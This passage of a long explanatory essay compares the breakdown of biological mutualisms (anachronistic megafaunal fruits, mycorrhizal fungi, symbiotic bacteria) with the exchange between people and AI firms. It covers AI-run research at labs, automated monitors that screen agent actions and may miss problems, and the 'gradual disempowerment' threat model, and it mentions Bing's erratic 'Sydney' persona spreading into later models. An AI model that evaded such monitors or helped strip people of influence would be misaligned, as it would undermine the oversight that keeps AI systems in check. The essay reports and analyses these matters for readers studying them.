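Megafaunal species had bigger fruits than their relatives in all 13 families the team could compare, but that result is almost inevitable because the definition is based on size. The size of seeds that living animals can disperse is more informative. Apart from tapirs and introduced livestock, the fruit-eaters left in the American tropics rarely disperse seeds more than about 4 centimetres wide. A plant with larger seeds has lost a disperser if an animal once swallowed them, but the definition can't establish whether one did.

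### Feeding tests and fossil teeth

Janzen and Martin had extended their idea to several North American plants, including persimmon, Osage orange and pawpaw. In *A Test of Potential Pleistocene Mammal Seed Dispersal in Anachronistic Fruits*, Boone, Davis and colleagues (2015) offered all three fruits to Asian elephants and horses, which are living relatives of the extinct mammals. Persimmon seeds sprouted sooner and more often after passing through an elephant, but Osage orange seeds did not benefit. Neither kind of seed survived passing through a horse, and both animals refused pawpaw. Boone and colleagues concluded that extinct elephants could have been important dispersers of persimmon but probably not of the other two. Asian elephants may differ from mastodons in their tastes and digestion, but the result suggests that a fruit's size is not a reliable guide to which animals once dispersed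 it.

Fossils can show what the extinct animals ate. In 2025, a team led by Erwin González Guarda published an analysis of 96 molars of the gomphothere *Notiomastodon platensis* from 40 sites in Chile. The teeth are about 30,000 to 12,000 years old. The team studied their chemistry and scratches, and dissolved hardened plaque from some of them to recover microscopic plant remains. The plaque contained starch and tissue typical of fleshy fruits such as those of the Chilean palm, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona news release *The disappearance of mastodons still threatens the native forests of South America*.

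The plaque evidence fills the largest gap in Janzen and Martin's argument, which had no direct evidence that gomphotheres ate such fruit. The release says it finally proves their hypothesis, but plaque can't show whether the seeds survived the animal's gut, or whether the palm's fruit evolved in response to gomphotheres. The supplement to González Guarda's preprint, *Robust fossil evidence for Proboscidean frugivory and its lasting impact*, is more cautious. It accepts that fruit-eating could have been limited to isolated events, and notes that nobody can tell exactly when an animal ate the plants preserved in its plaque. It attributes the lack of similar evidence elsewhere in South America to most gomphothere fossils coming from open country.

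The team also modelled the present condition of plants with megafaunal fruit. In central Chile, 40 per cent of these species are threatened, four times the rate in tropical regions where tapirs or monkeys can still move the seeds. One of the threatened species is *Gomortega keule*, the only member of its family. Muñoz-Concha, Muñoz and Loayza (2020), in *Anachronic Fruit Traits and Natural History Suggest Extinct Megafauna Herbivores*, report that no large animal suited to its fruit remains where it grows. The regional difference would be expected if substitute dispersers matter, but central Chile also differs from the tropics in climate and land use, either of which could endanger these plants.

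### How the plants survive and what they lose

Substitute dispersers explain much of the plants' survival. Rodents such as agoutis bury seeds in scattered stores. *Predators and dispersers* explains that they usually hide more than they need and forget some. They also eat many of the seeds, so whether a rodent helps or harms a plant depends on how many it leaves uneaten. Floods carry seeds in the Pantanal, and cattle, feral pigs and tapirs eat some of the fruit. Many of the plants can also persist without seeds for a while, since 84 per cent of the species that Guimarães and colleagues assessed resprout vigorously or spread vegetatively.

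People have spread other plants that lost their dispersers. Osage orange grew only in small parts of Texas, Oklahoma and Arkansas when European settlers arrived, according to *Seed dispersal of Diospyros virginiana in the past and the present*, and planting has since spread it across most of temperate North America. In the Brazilian data, the species that people used most tended to have heavy fruits with many seeds, and many-seeded species also had wider ranges. People may have spread those plants, or may have found uses for plants that were already widespread.

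Many of the animals that now disperse the seeds don't carry them as far as a gomphothere could have. Guimarães and colleagues estimate that rodents, monkeys and large birds usually move big seeds between 10 metres and a kilometre, whereas very large mammals could regularly have carried them 1 to 10 kilometres. Tapirs and introduced animals such as feral pigs can probably still carry them that far. Where seeds travel less far, young trees tend to grow in clumps, ranges shrink and populations exchange fewer genes. Populations of several large-fruited Brazilian trees differ markedly in their genes, as they would if seed movement were restricted. Without DNA from before the extinctions, it is hard to say how much of that difference arose afterwards.

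Researchers can study only the plants that survived the loss of their dispersers. The Arnold Arboretum's *Anachronistic fruits and the ghosts who haunt them* takes the narrow ranges of some big-fruited plants as a sign that others may have died out along with the animals that spread their seeds. Janzen and Martin knew of no fossil evidence for such losses.

A tree that still makes fruit for an extinct animal is using resources to attract a disperser that no longer comes. Suppose that making the pulp reduces the tree's growth by 10 units, and that long-distance dispersal used to bring a benefit worth 25. The tree's balance has fallen from +15 to −10. A parasite might cause the same loss, but when the fruit rots, no former partner gains from it, so the tree has been abandoned rather than parasitized. An agouti that eats the pulp and drops the nut adds little to the loss, because the tree has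 already made the pulp. A beetle that kills the seed does add to the harm, but it was never a partner.

### Evolution, replacement or delay

Kenya's fenced acacias cut their rewards to ants within a decade because each tree could adjust them. A tree that can't adjust its fruit has to evolve fruits that are smaller or take less energy to make, which takes generations. Janzen and Martin thought the 10,000 years since the dispersers died out was too short for this in trees that live 100 to 500 years. Guimarães and colleagues estimated that the same period spanned 100 to 200 generations for some tropical species, and thought their survival for that long without good dispersers needed explaining.

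Two hundred generations were enough to transform the effect of *Wolbachia*. By a rough calculation, a tree variant with a 5 per cent advantage from fruit that takes less energy to produce could go from 1 in 20,000 to nearly half the population in that time. A tree with a 200-year generation would have had only 50 generations, in which the variant would reach about 1 in 1,700. Evolutionary delay is therefore a good explanation for the slowest-breeding trees and a weaker one for the rest, unless the energy saving brings only a small advantage or the necessary mutations are rare.

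Large fruit could also have persisted because it still gets seeds dispersed. If rodents or cattle prefer trees with plenty of pulp, they may now maintain a trait that gomphotheres once favoured. Shared ancestry is another possibility, since many plants inherited their type of fruit from ancestors that lived in very different conditions. All of these histories lead to the same large fruit today, and knowing when the gomphotheres died out doesn't show which one is correct.

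The line of flies that researchers had kept alive since 1988 mattered more than the dates, because it let them put the old *Wolbachia* into modern flies and test it beside its descendants. Researchers can't do the same with the fruits, because they have no living tree line from before the extinctions and no living gomphotheres to feed. Ancient seeds and fruit remains could at least show whether size changed after the animals disappeared, but where people were also choosing which plants to grow, a change would have more than one possible cause. Wild squash may have been heading for extinction as its seeds travelled less, until people in the Americas domesticated it. They began to change its fruit as they took over dispersing its seeds, so the squash gained a new disperser and evolved at the same time.

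## How often mutualisms break down

Researchers chose most of the cases described so far because the partnership had changed or seemed likely to. These cases show that mutualisms can weaken, end or turn parasitic, but not how many do.

### The warning and the objection

*Mutualisms in a changing world* warned in 2010 that rapid environmental damage could turn mutualists into antagonists, or lead them to switch partners or abandon the partnership. Because mutualisms can tie species to a common fate, losing a mutualism could spread the damage to other species.

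The ecologist Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that mutualisms rarely turn parasitic in nature, that there is little evidence that natural selection favours cheaters, and that parasites seldom descend from mutualists.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The warning is about what environmental change can cause, while Frederickson's argument is mainly about how often one of those results, parasitism, happens. Both could be right if many mutualisms ended in abandonment instead.

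Nutrient pollution provides some of the broadest support for the warning that mutualisms can break down when conditions change. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined published results on partnerships between photosynthetic and non-photosynthetic organisms. On land and in the sea, extra nutrients almost always benefited the photosynthetic partner at the other's expense. The partner that loses is the symbiont in mycorrhizas (the fungus) and the host in corals, so being the host doesn't protect a partner. But a partner that benefits less isn't necessarily worse off than it would be alone, and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi can't live alone.

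*Cheaters must prosper* notes that fitness data are scarce. This fits Frederickson's point about cheaters, but a lack of data is weak evidence that cheaters are rare.

Theorists may also have exaggerated the threat. Grasso and colleagues point out that several prominent models, including Neuhauser and Fargione's, assume that an organism always loses by giving something to its partner. If so, it would always gain by giving less, and cheating would be a constant danger. In many of their own simulations, neither the plant nor the fungus could help itself and harm the other by changing what it gave. This could happen if a plant had sugar to spare but badly needed phosphorus. Withholding the sugar would benefit the plant little, and it would get less phosphorus as its fungus shrank.

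### Changes in size and changes in sign

In 2014, Chamberlain, Bronstein and Rudgers published a meta-analysis of how much the effects of species on one another vary. According to Hoeksema and Bruna, it covered 247 studies of mutualism, predation and competition, and measured context dependence in two ways. One was whether an effect changed sign between conditions. The other was the coefficient of variation:

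coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the effect across conditions / average effect

The effects of mutualisms often varied substantially with context, but not consistently more than those of predation or competition. This counts against the idea that mutualisms are unusually changeable. They may seem so partly because biologists call a mutualist a parasite once its effect on its partner becomes negative, but still call a predator a predator when its effect on its prey weakens.

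The two measures can rank the same fungi in opposite orders. Suppose one fungus adds 30, 20 and 10 units to a plant's growth in three soils. Its coefficient of variation is 0.5, and it never harms the plant. Another fungus adds 10 units in each of nine soils and reduces growth by 1 unit in a tenth soil. Its coefficient is lower, at 0.39, even though its effect changes sign.

Sign changes can also appear by chance. If a partner brings the same small benefit in two soils, and that benefit is only as large as the standard error of each estimate, each estimate has a 16 per cent chance of falling below zero. The two estimates will then have opposite signs about 27 per cent of the time. A study can also miss a real reversal by testing too few conditions. A simple count of reversals could therefore be too high or too low.

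The available studies are also an uneven sample of mutualisms. Hoeksema and Bruna contrast the thousands of experiments on mycorrhizas with the surprisingly few explicit tests of context in several other mutualisms, including those involving ants that protect plants, cleaner fish, corals with their algae, and insects defended by bacteria. Across published experiments, the effects of ants on the plants they protect do not generally depend on context, so the changes in Kenya's acacias may not be typical.

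### Warming and carbon dioxide

Warming damages the exchange between many corals and their algae, but it may improve the exchange between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, because the fungi tolerate cold poorly. More carbon dioxide might also help by making it easier for plants to produce the sugar they give the fungi. Duarte and Maherali (2022) tested both ideas in *A meta‐analysis of the effects of climate change on the mutualism*, using results from 52 articles. These contained 151 trials that varied temperature and 115 that varied carbon dioxide, all comparing plants with and without added fungi.

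The benefit to the plant is given as a standardised mean difference, which is the average weight of plants with fungi minus that of plants without, divided by the standard deviation among plants. A value of 1 means that plants with fungi were on average one standard deviation heavier.

| Change in conditions | Benefit to domesticated plants | Benefit to wild plants |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler to normal temperature | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 3.83 |
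| Normal to warmer temperature | 1.55 to 2.43 | 0.38 to 2.57 |
| Normal to higher carbon dioxide | 3.62 to 3.87 | 4.17 to 4.78 |

The benefit rose in every comparison, but only the rise in wild plants between cooler and normal temperatures was statistically clear. Carbon dioxide made no detectable difference. The only negative average (−0.26) came from wild plants at low carbon dioxide, but few trials tested that condition, and the true value could easily be zero.

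The figures for wild plants are unreliable, partly because only 29 of the 151 temperature trials used wild plants. Their score at normal temperatures is 3.83 in one row and 0.38 in the next because the two rows draw on different sets of experiments. This gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on which plants and fungi researchers tested.

The warmer treatments averaged 9.5 °C above normal, far more than the 1 to 3.7 °C of global warming that Duarte and Maherali cite as the forecast for this century. They suggest that experiments with such strong heating could underestimate the benefit of milder warming, because plants in extreme heat use more carbon and have less left for fungi.

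Duarte and Maherali's results make it unlikely that warming or carbon dioxide alone will end this mutualism, which is what Frederickson would expect. But when an experiment also varied fertilizer, they used only the plants in the control or unfertilized soil. This was sensible for isolating the effects of climate, but it excluded fertilized soil, the condition most likely to make the fungi harmful. Very few experiments have combined warming with extra nutrients, and their results do not yet agree.

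### Plants that lost their fungi

In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues looked for permanent losses of partnerships, which experiments lasting a few months can't detect. They collected records of whether 3,736 species of seed plants associate with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, then used the plants' family tree to infer where lineages had lost or regained the association.

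The ancestor of all seed plants almost certainly had arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years. About 25 lineages lost them completely, an estimate with a standard deviation of about 8 across 100 versions of the evolutionary tree. The losses were few, but each could pass to many descendants, and 10 to 20 per cent of plant species today have none of these fungi.

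The team then checked whether these plants had another source of nutrients. In the data, 820 species had other root partners, such as different mycorrhizal fungi or nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Another 109 got nutrients in other ways, such as eating insects, parasitizing other organisms, or growing cluster roots, which are dense tufts of fine rootlets that extract scarce minerals from the soil.

| Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi | Alternative source of nutrients | Stability over evolutionary time |
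|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | High |
| Present | Present | Lower |
| Absent | Absent | Low |
| Absent | Present | High |

Lineages with neither the fungi nor an alternative, including some relatives of cabbage, all arose within the past 30 million years, which is recent on this timescale. Plants could reach the stable state without fungi by two routes. Some gained an alternative first, which may have made the fungi unnecessary. Others lost the fungi first, perhaps by losing genes needed for the partnership, and survived because they soon evolved an alternative. The main pattern held even when the team assumed that a quarter of their records were wrong.

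The study deliberately leaves out short-term breakdowns, such as a plant reducing its fungi in fertilized soil. Werner and colleagues also call their count a lower bound, because it excludes plants that drop one fungal species but keep others. The count also misses lineages that lost their fungi, found no alternative and died out. The apparent rule that a loss lasts only when the plant has an alternative may therefore reflect which plants survived more than which ones lost their fungi.

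The family tree can't show whether the fungi had become harmful before plants abandoned them. One possible cause of the losses is a move to richer soil, where the fungi might first have become parasites. Some of the plants counted as having abandoned the partnership became parasites themselves, feeding on mycorrhizal fungi.

### Bacteria that leave their hosts

Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, treat the breakdown of mutualism as one of five major transitions in bacteria's relations with their hosts, and conclude that each has happened many times. But mutualistic bacteria appear to become parasites only rarely. They more often return to living without a host, as some Actinobacteria that once lived with ants have done.

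Bacteria that hosts pick up from the environment may be especially likely to leave the partnership. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* describes how adapting to life outside a host can make a bacterium less useful as a symbiont, and notes that such bacteria often lose the ability to form lasting associations with hosts. A bacterium that can no longer enter a plant's roots neither helps the plant nor takes its sugar. The clover rhizobia from Michigan's fertilized plots, by contrast, still occupied nodules but helped the plant less.

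Mutualists sometimes have parasitic descendants, such as the non-pollinating yucca moths and fig wasps. The bacterium that causes Q fever may be another example, since its family tree suggests that it evolved from helpful bacteria that ticks inherit, though its full history is uncertain. But abandoning the mutualism seems to be a more common lasting result than parasitism, at least in bacteria and in plants with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi.

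### Abandonment in the laboratory

*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, the study mentioned at the beginning, shows that a partnership can end this way within a few weeks. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues used two strains of *E. coli*, one unable to make the amino acid isoleucine and the other unable to make methionine. Neither could grow alone without added amino acids, but together each supplied the one the other lacked.

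The team grew 48 mixed cultures in each of three treatments: no stress, 3 per cent salt, and p-nitrophenol, a pollutant that damages cell membranes. Every two days they moved a twentieth of each culture to fresh medium, for 20 rounds, or about 80 generations. Without stress, both strains persisted. Under stress, the populations shrank drastically, but many recovered.

| Treatment | Cultures that survived | Strains left at the end |
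|---|---|---|
| No stress | 48 of 48 | Both |
| Salt | 37 of 48 | Only the strain that had needed isoleucine |
| p-Nitrophenol | 41 of 48 | Only the strain that had needed isoleucine |

All the survivors could now grow without added isoleucine. The original gene was still missing, but 14 of the 15 populations sequenced from each stress had mutations in genes for making other amino acids, which probably let the cells make isoleucine by another route. Strains that had recovered in salt tolerated p-nitrophenol about as well as strains that had recovered in p-nitrophenol, and vice versa. The strains therefore seem to have survived more because they no longer needed outside isoleucine than because they adapted to a specific stress.

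Two comparisons suggest that depending on a partner had made the bacteria vulnerable. Their ancestor, which could make every amino acid, did not collapse under either stress. The dependent strains also did not collapse when the researchers grew them separately and supplied the missing amino acid. The cause of this vulnerability is still unclear, because extra isoleucine did not make the strain that needed it less sensitive to salt.

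The strain that needed methionine died out in every stressed culture. Its partner may have survived each time because it was more common, by 2.5 to 1 before the stress, and so had more chances to produce a useful mutation. More kinds of mutation may also have worked for it. The strain that died out had lost its supplier, but there is no sign that its former partner had begun to exploit it.

None of the 96 stressed partnerships survived as a partnership, but this is weak evidence of how often natural ones fail. The researchers chose stresses severe enough to kill the pair, and each strain lacked only one gene for making an amino acid. A symbiont that has lost hundreds of genes over millions of years could hardly regain its independence as easily, so the same stress might kill both it and its partner.

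### Why both sides have good evidence

The same events can support either position, as an invented example shows. Suppose conditions change for 1,000 mutualisms. In 600 the benefit shrinks but remains positive, in 40 one partner is harmed overall, and the rest do not change. Of those 40, 25 become beneficial again when conditions improve, 10 break up, 4 end in extinction and 1 remains parasitic.

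Researchers who ran experiments during the change would find that 64 per cent of the mutualisms had deteriorated and that 4 per cent had turned parasitic, and they could reasonably warn that mutualisms are sensitive to change. Researchers who drew family trees a million years later would find ten abandonments and one parasite descended from a mutualist, and could reasonably say that mutualisms rarely produce parasites. Those trees would not show the 25 mutualisms that recovered or the 4 that died out.

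All ten abandonments in this example began with a period of parasitism. Six and Klepzig suggest that harmful partnerships soon break up, which implies that this pattern could be common in nature. If so, the frequency of abandonment would show that parasitism is usually brief rather than rare. But plants and bacteria may also leave partners that are still helpful once they have something better. The comparative evidence does not yet show whether parasitism came before abandonment.

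A short study can also lead to the opposite mistake, in which a partner that is beneficial in the long term is classed as a parasite. In a model that John Jaenike contributed to Hoeksema and Bruna's chapter, an insect passes a protective bacterium to 97 per cent of its young. A parasite kills or sterilizes every insect it infects, except those carrying the bacterium. If the parasite infects 5 per cent of insects in every generation, the model's rules imply that the share of insects carrying the bacterium settles at 40 per cent. If it instead infects all the insects in one generation out of every 20, the average infection rate is the same, but the average share carrying the bacterium rises to about 74 per cent.

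Researchers who compared insects with and without the bacterium during the 19 generations between epidemics would see no benefit from it. If the bacterium also used some of the host's resources, as a similar one does in pea aphids, they would record it as a parasite. Yet every insect without it would die or become sterile in the next epidemic.

No one has yet measured how often mutualisms break down across a representative sample. Werner and colleagues come closest for one very old partnership, but they consider only permanent losses on the plants' side. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to choose partnerships regardless of how fragile they seemed, and test them under different conditions in proportion to how often each occurs in nature. They would also have to measure the fitness of both partners and record the partnerships that disappeared.

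## What people and AI systems give each other today

Biologists have to measure both the symbiont's gain and the host's loss to show that a mutualism has turned parasitic. Nobody can yet measure an AI system's gain. It has no fitness in the biological sense, since companies decide which models to copy, change or retire, and nobody has established that it has welfare. So when people accuse AI of extracting something from them, they usually mean the companies that own it.

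What those firms gain is also hard to measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and reported a net loss of $104 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of that loss was a non-cash accounting charge, but in its latest quarter the company still spent slightly more on its operations than it earned. Its owners gain mostly through the value of their shares, which Anthropic's planned stock market listing put at about $1 trillion. Under the proposed structure, the seven founders would control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust would elect a majority of the board. Customers and the people whose writing trained the models get no vote in return for what they supply.

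### What people supply

| What people supply | What it is used for | How far AI has replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code | Training models | Partly, as AI writes more of the new code |
| Feedback and supervision | Correcting and checking models | Partly, as AI does most routine monitoring |
| Research labour | Designing and building new models | Mostly for writing code, little for setting priorities |
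| Money | Chips, data centres and staff | Not replaced |
| Electricity | Running the chips | Not replaced |
| Legal permission | Building data centres and selling services | Not replaced |

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and code, most of which people originally wrote. Developers also train them on synthetic data, which other models produce. The human share of new material is shrinking fastest in programming. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of functions in the programming language Python in the United States. The AI coding tool Claude Code accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public commits on the site, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic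 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A model trained on recent public code therefore learns partly from code that other models wrote. But those models learned from human code, so the figures don't show that AI could have learned to code without it. They also don't show whether AI still needs new human work. To find out, developers have to train otherwise identical models with and without that work and compare the results.

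AI has also taken over much of the routine supervision of other AI. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. These counts don't show how many serious problems the monitors missed.

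### How much research AI now does

Claude has written more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code base, according to a company filing described in The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. Research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results. To track this wider work, Anthropic rates its AI research and development from 0 to 5 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

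Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. People still supervise work at level 4, so the 26 per cent doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

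OpenAI's figures also show agents doing a great deal of work with human help. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Agents had also replaced some of the help researchers gave one another. Fewer people were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped fix failed experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

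But over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still set research priorities. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and left out uncertain cases, so these figures are also approximate.

#### Whether research has sped up

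Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which its AI is improving twice as fast as before and automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. In August, the company estimated that the pace had less than doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then published the results of an 11-week investigation on 5 November. Anthropic's scores on capability tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the overall speed-up, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. People mostly used the AI as an assistant and remained in control.

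METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on the overall rate of progress and on expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

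Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The acceleration is also harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. The blogger Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

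Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than the doubling in the pace of progress. One reason may be that people overestimate their own gains. Another is that a project can speed up much less than one of its parts. If coding takes 60 days of a 100-day project and becomes 12 times as fast, it takes 5 days and the whole project takes 45, which makes the project only 2.2 times as fast. The Next Web reports that human review of code had become the slowest stage at Anthropic. Such stages limit the gain from faster coding but don't stop progress, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further advances.

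### Money, power and permission

AI firms still depend on other people's money. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and much of this spending extends to 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027. At the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so without further growth these payments would use about 87 per cent of it. Investors can cover the shortfall for a time. Some of them, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, also supply the industry with equipment.

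The firms need electricity on a similar scale. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators. Reuters could not verify the report. People and ordinary companies still build the generators and power lines.

Governments can also refuse permission or make it expensive. The Business Times reported that AI-related shares fell sharply in early November as investors expected politicians to regulate data centres more strictly. Those investors evidently believed that the industry still needed public consent, though their fears don't show what governments will do.

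### What people receive

Some of the best evidence about what people gain from AI comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. It matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

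| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The study also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Programmers were producing much more code, but the study detected little gain for the people who use software. It didn't cover software that companies make for themselves, and it could judge quality only indirectly. It also wasn't a randomized trial, although the team found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they adopted the tools.

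Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simplified version with equal weights:

output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

A is the work AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. Doubling A then raises output by only 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. Human effort is what limits output here, and more AI makes extra human effort more valuable. Similarly, nitrogen fertilizer can increase a plant's need for phosphorus.

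Randomized trials could measure the benefit more directly, but they are becoming harder to run. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19 per cent less productive with AI tools that are now out of date. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that when METR tried to measure the effect again, many developers wouldn't work without AI, so it could no longer get a reliable comparison. Biologists have a similar problem with obligate partners, which can't survive apart. The developers' refusal shows that they prefer to work with AI, but not that they have lost the ability to work without it.

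Surveys provide weaker evidence. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey estimated that in March 2025 their work was 1.3 times as valuable with AI as without it, and that a year later it was twice as valuable with AI as without it. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before. The benefits are also uneven. In the study by Daniotti and colleagues, experienced developers became more productive, while those early in their careers gained no significant benefit.

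All these studies measure the human side of the exchange, mostly output at work. They don't measure what users might lose in skill, privacy or human company. A link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness wouldn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people may talk to them more. Even a randomized trial can't measure a chatbot's net effect if every participant uses one.

### Smartphones as parasites

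In 2025, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued that smartphones had moved from mutualism to parasitism. Phones at first helped people keep in touch and find information. The Australian National University, where Brown works, quotes her view that some apps now serve their makers and advertisers "more faithfully than their human users". These apps work against the user's goals to achieve the company's by keeping people scrolling, encouraging them to click on advertisements and sometimes provoking outrage.

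Brown and Brooks draw on the example of reef fish, which chase or leave a cleaner that bites them. Brown says that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users often can't detect it, and they find it hard to give up their phones because they rely on them for tasks such as memory and navigation. In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice is not enough, because companies know so much more than their users. They want laws to restrict addictive features and the collection and sale of personal data, and they cite Australia's social media ban for children as an example of collective action.

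Brown and Brooks define a parasite more loosely than is usual for plants and fungi. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, they describe it as a species that benefits from a close relationship while its host bears a cost. But hosts of mutualists bear costs too. To show that phones are parasites in the stricter sense, Brown and Brooks would need evidence that people are worse off with them than without them, and researchers still dispute how much harm phones do.

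People keep choosing their phones, and often pay a lot for them. This is some evidence that they benefit, but not proof, just as fish queueing for a cleaner didn't prove that cleaning helped them. A person who gives up a phone loses touch with friends who keep theirs, and so may be worse off even if the whole group would be better off without phones. Uninfected flies were in a similar position once *Wolbachia* had become common.

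Another objection is that a phone may not be a separate partner. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) considers whether devices could be proper parts of a person. But a phone that stores someone's memories can still send their data to an advertiser. Brown and Brooks accept that phones can both help and harm people, and Downes (2025) quotes their description of phones as "symbiotic partners" that partly reflect the goals of the companies behind them.

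The argument applies only partly to AI firms that charge their users. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and usage fees, so it gains when customers use Claude more, whether or not the extra use helps them. But customers who see too little benefit can spend less. The Business Times reports that some companies were cutting back on AI when Anthropic released a cheaper version of one of its models in November. Writers whose work has already been used to train a model have less power, because taking their business elsewhere doesn't remove what the model learned from their work.

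## Which changes could make human–AI exchange one-sided

People other than writers may also lose bargaining power as AI improves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that almost everyone could lose influence as AI takes over one human contribution after another. Their argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power.

### Why societies serve people

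The economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, though Kulveit and colleagues stress that this isn't automatic. It happens partly because people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so people do most of the producing and buying.

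If AI does the work instead of people, companies and governments have less reason to look after them. People's deliberate control over these institutions also weakens, since a strike has no effect when nobody needs the workers. AI would also be better than people at pursuing activities that are already profitable at the public's expense. The damage then spreads, for example when a company uses its growing profits to lobby against regulation. If the economy, the state and culture all change this way, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the means to survive.

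Kulveit and colleagues explain the cultural part by comparing ideas that spread by helping the people who hold them to mutualists, and ideas that spread by exploiting those people to parasites. Harmful ideologies needed living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that can store and spread ideas would weaken that limit. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and another company's model showed a similar personality after a few lines of prompting.

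The main dispute is whether people can keep deliberate control once nobody needs their work. A citizen without a job can still vote, own shares and go to court. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to fade. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that people would probably fight back long before these powers faded.

A one-sided exchange could mean extraction, in which the owners of AI still want people's money, data or attention and get them on terms that grow worse for people. It could also mean abandonment, in which the owners want nothing from people and stop providing for them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. That comparison fits extraction better, because farmers keep cattle for meat and milk. People who supplied nothing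 would be more like the working horses that farmers gave up when they bought tractors.

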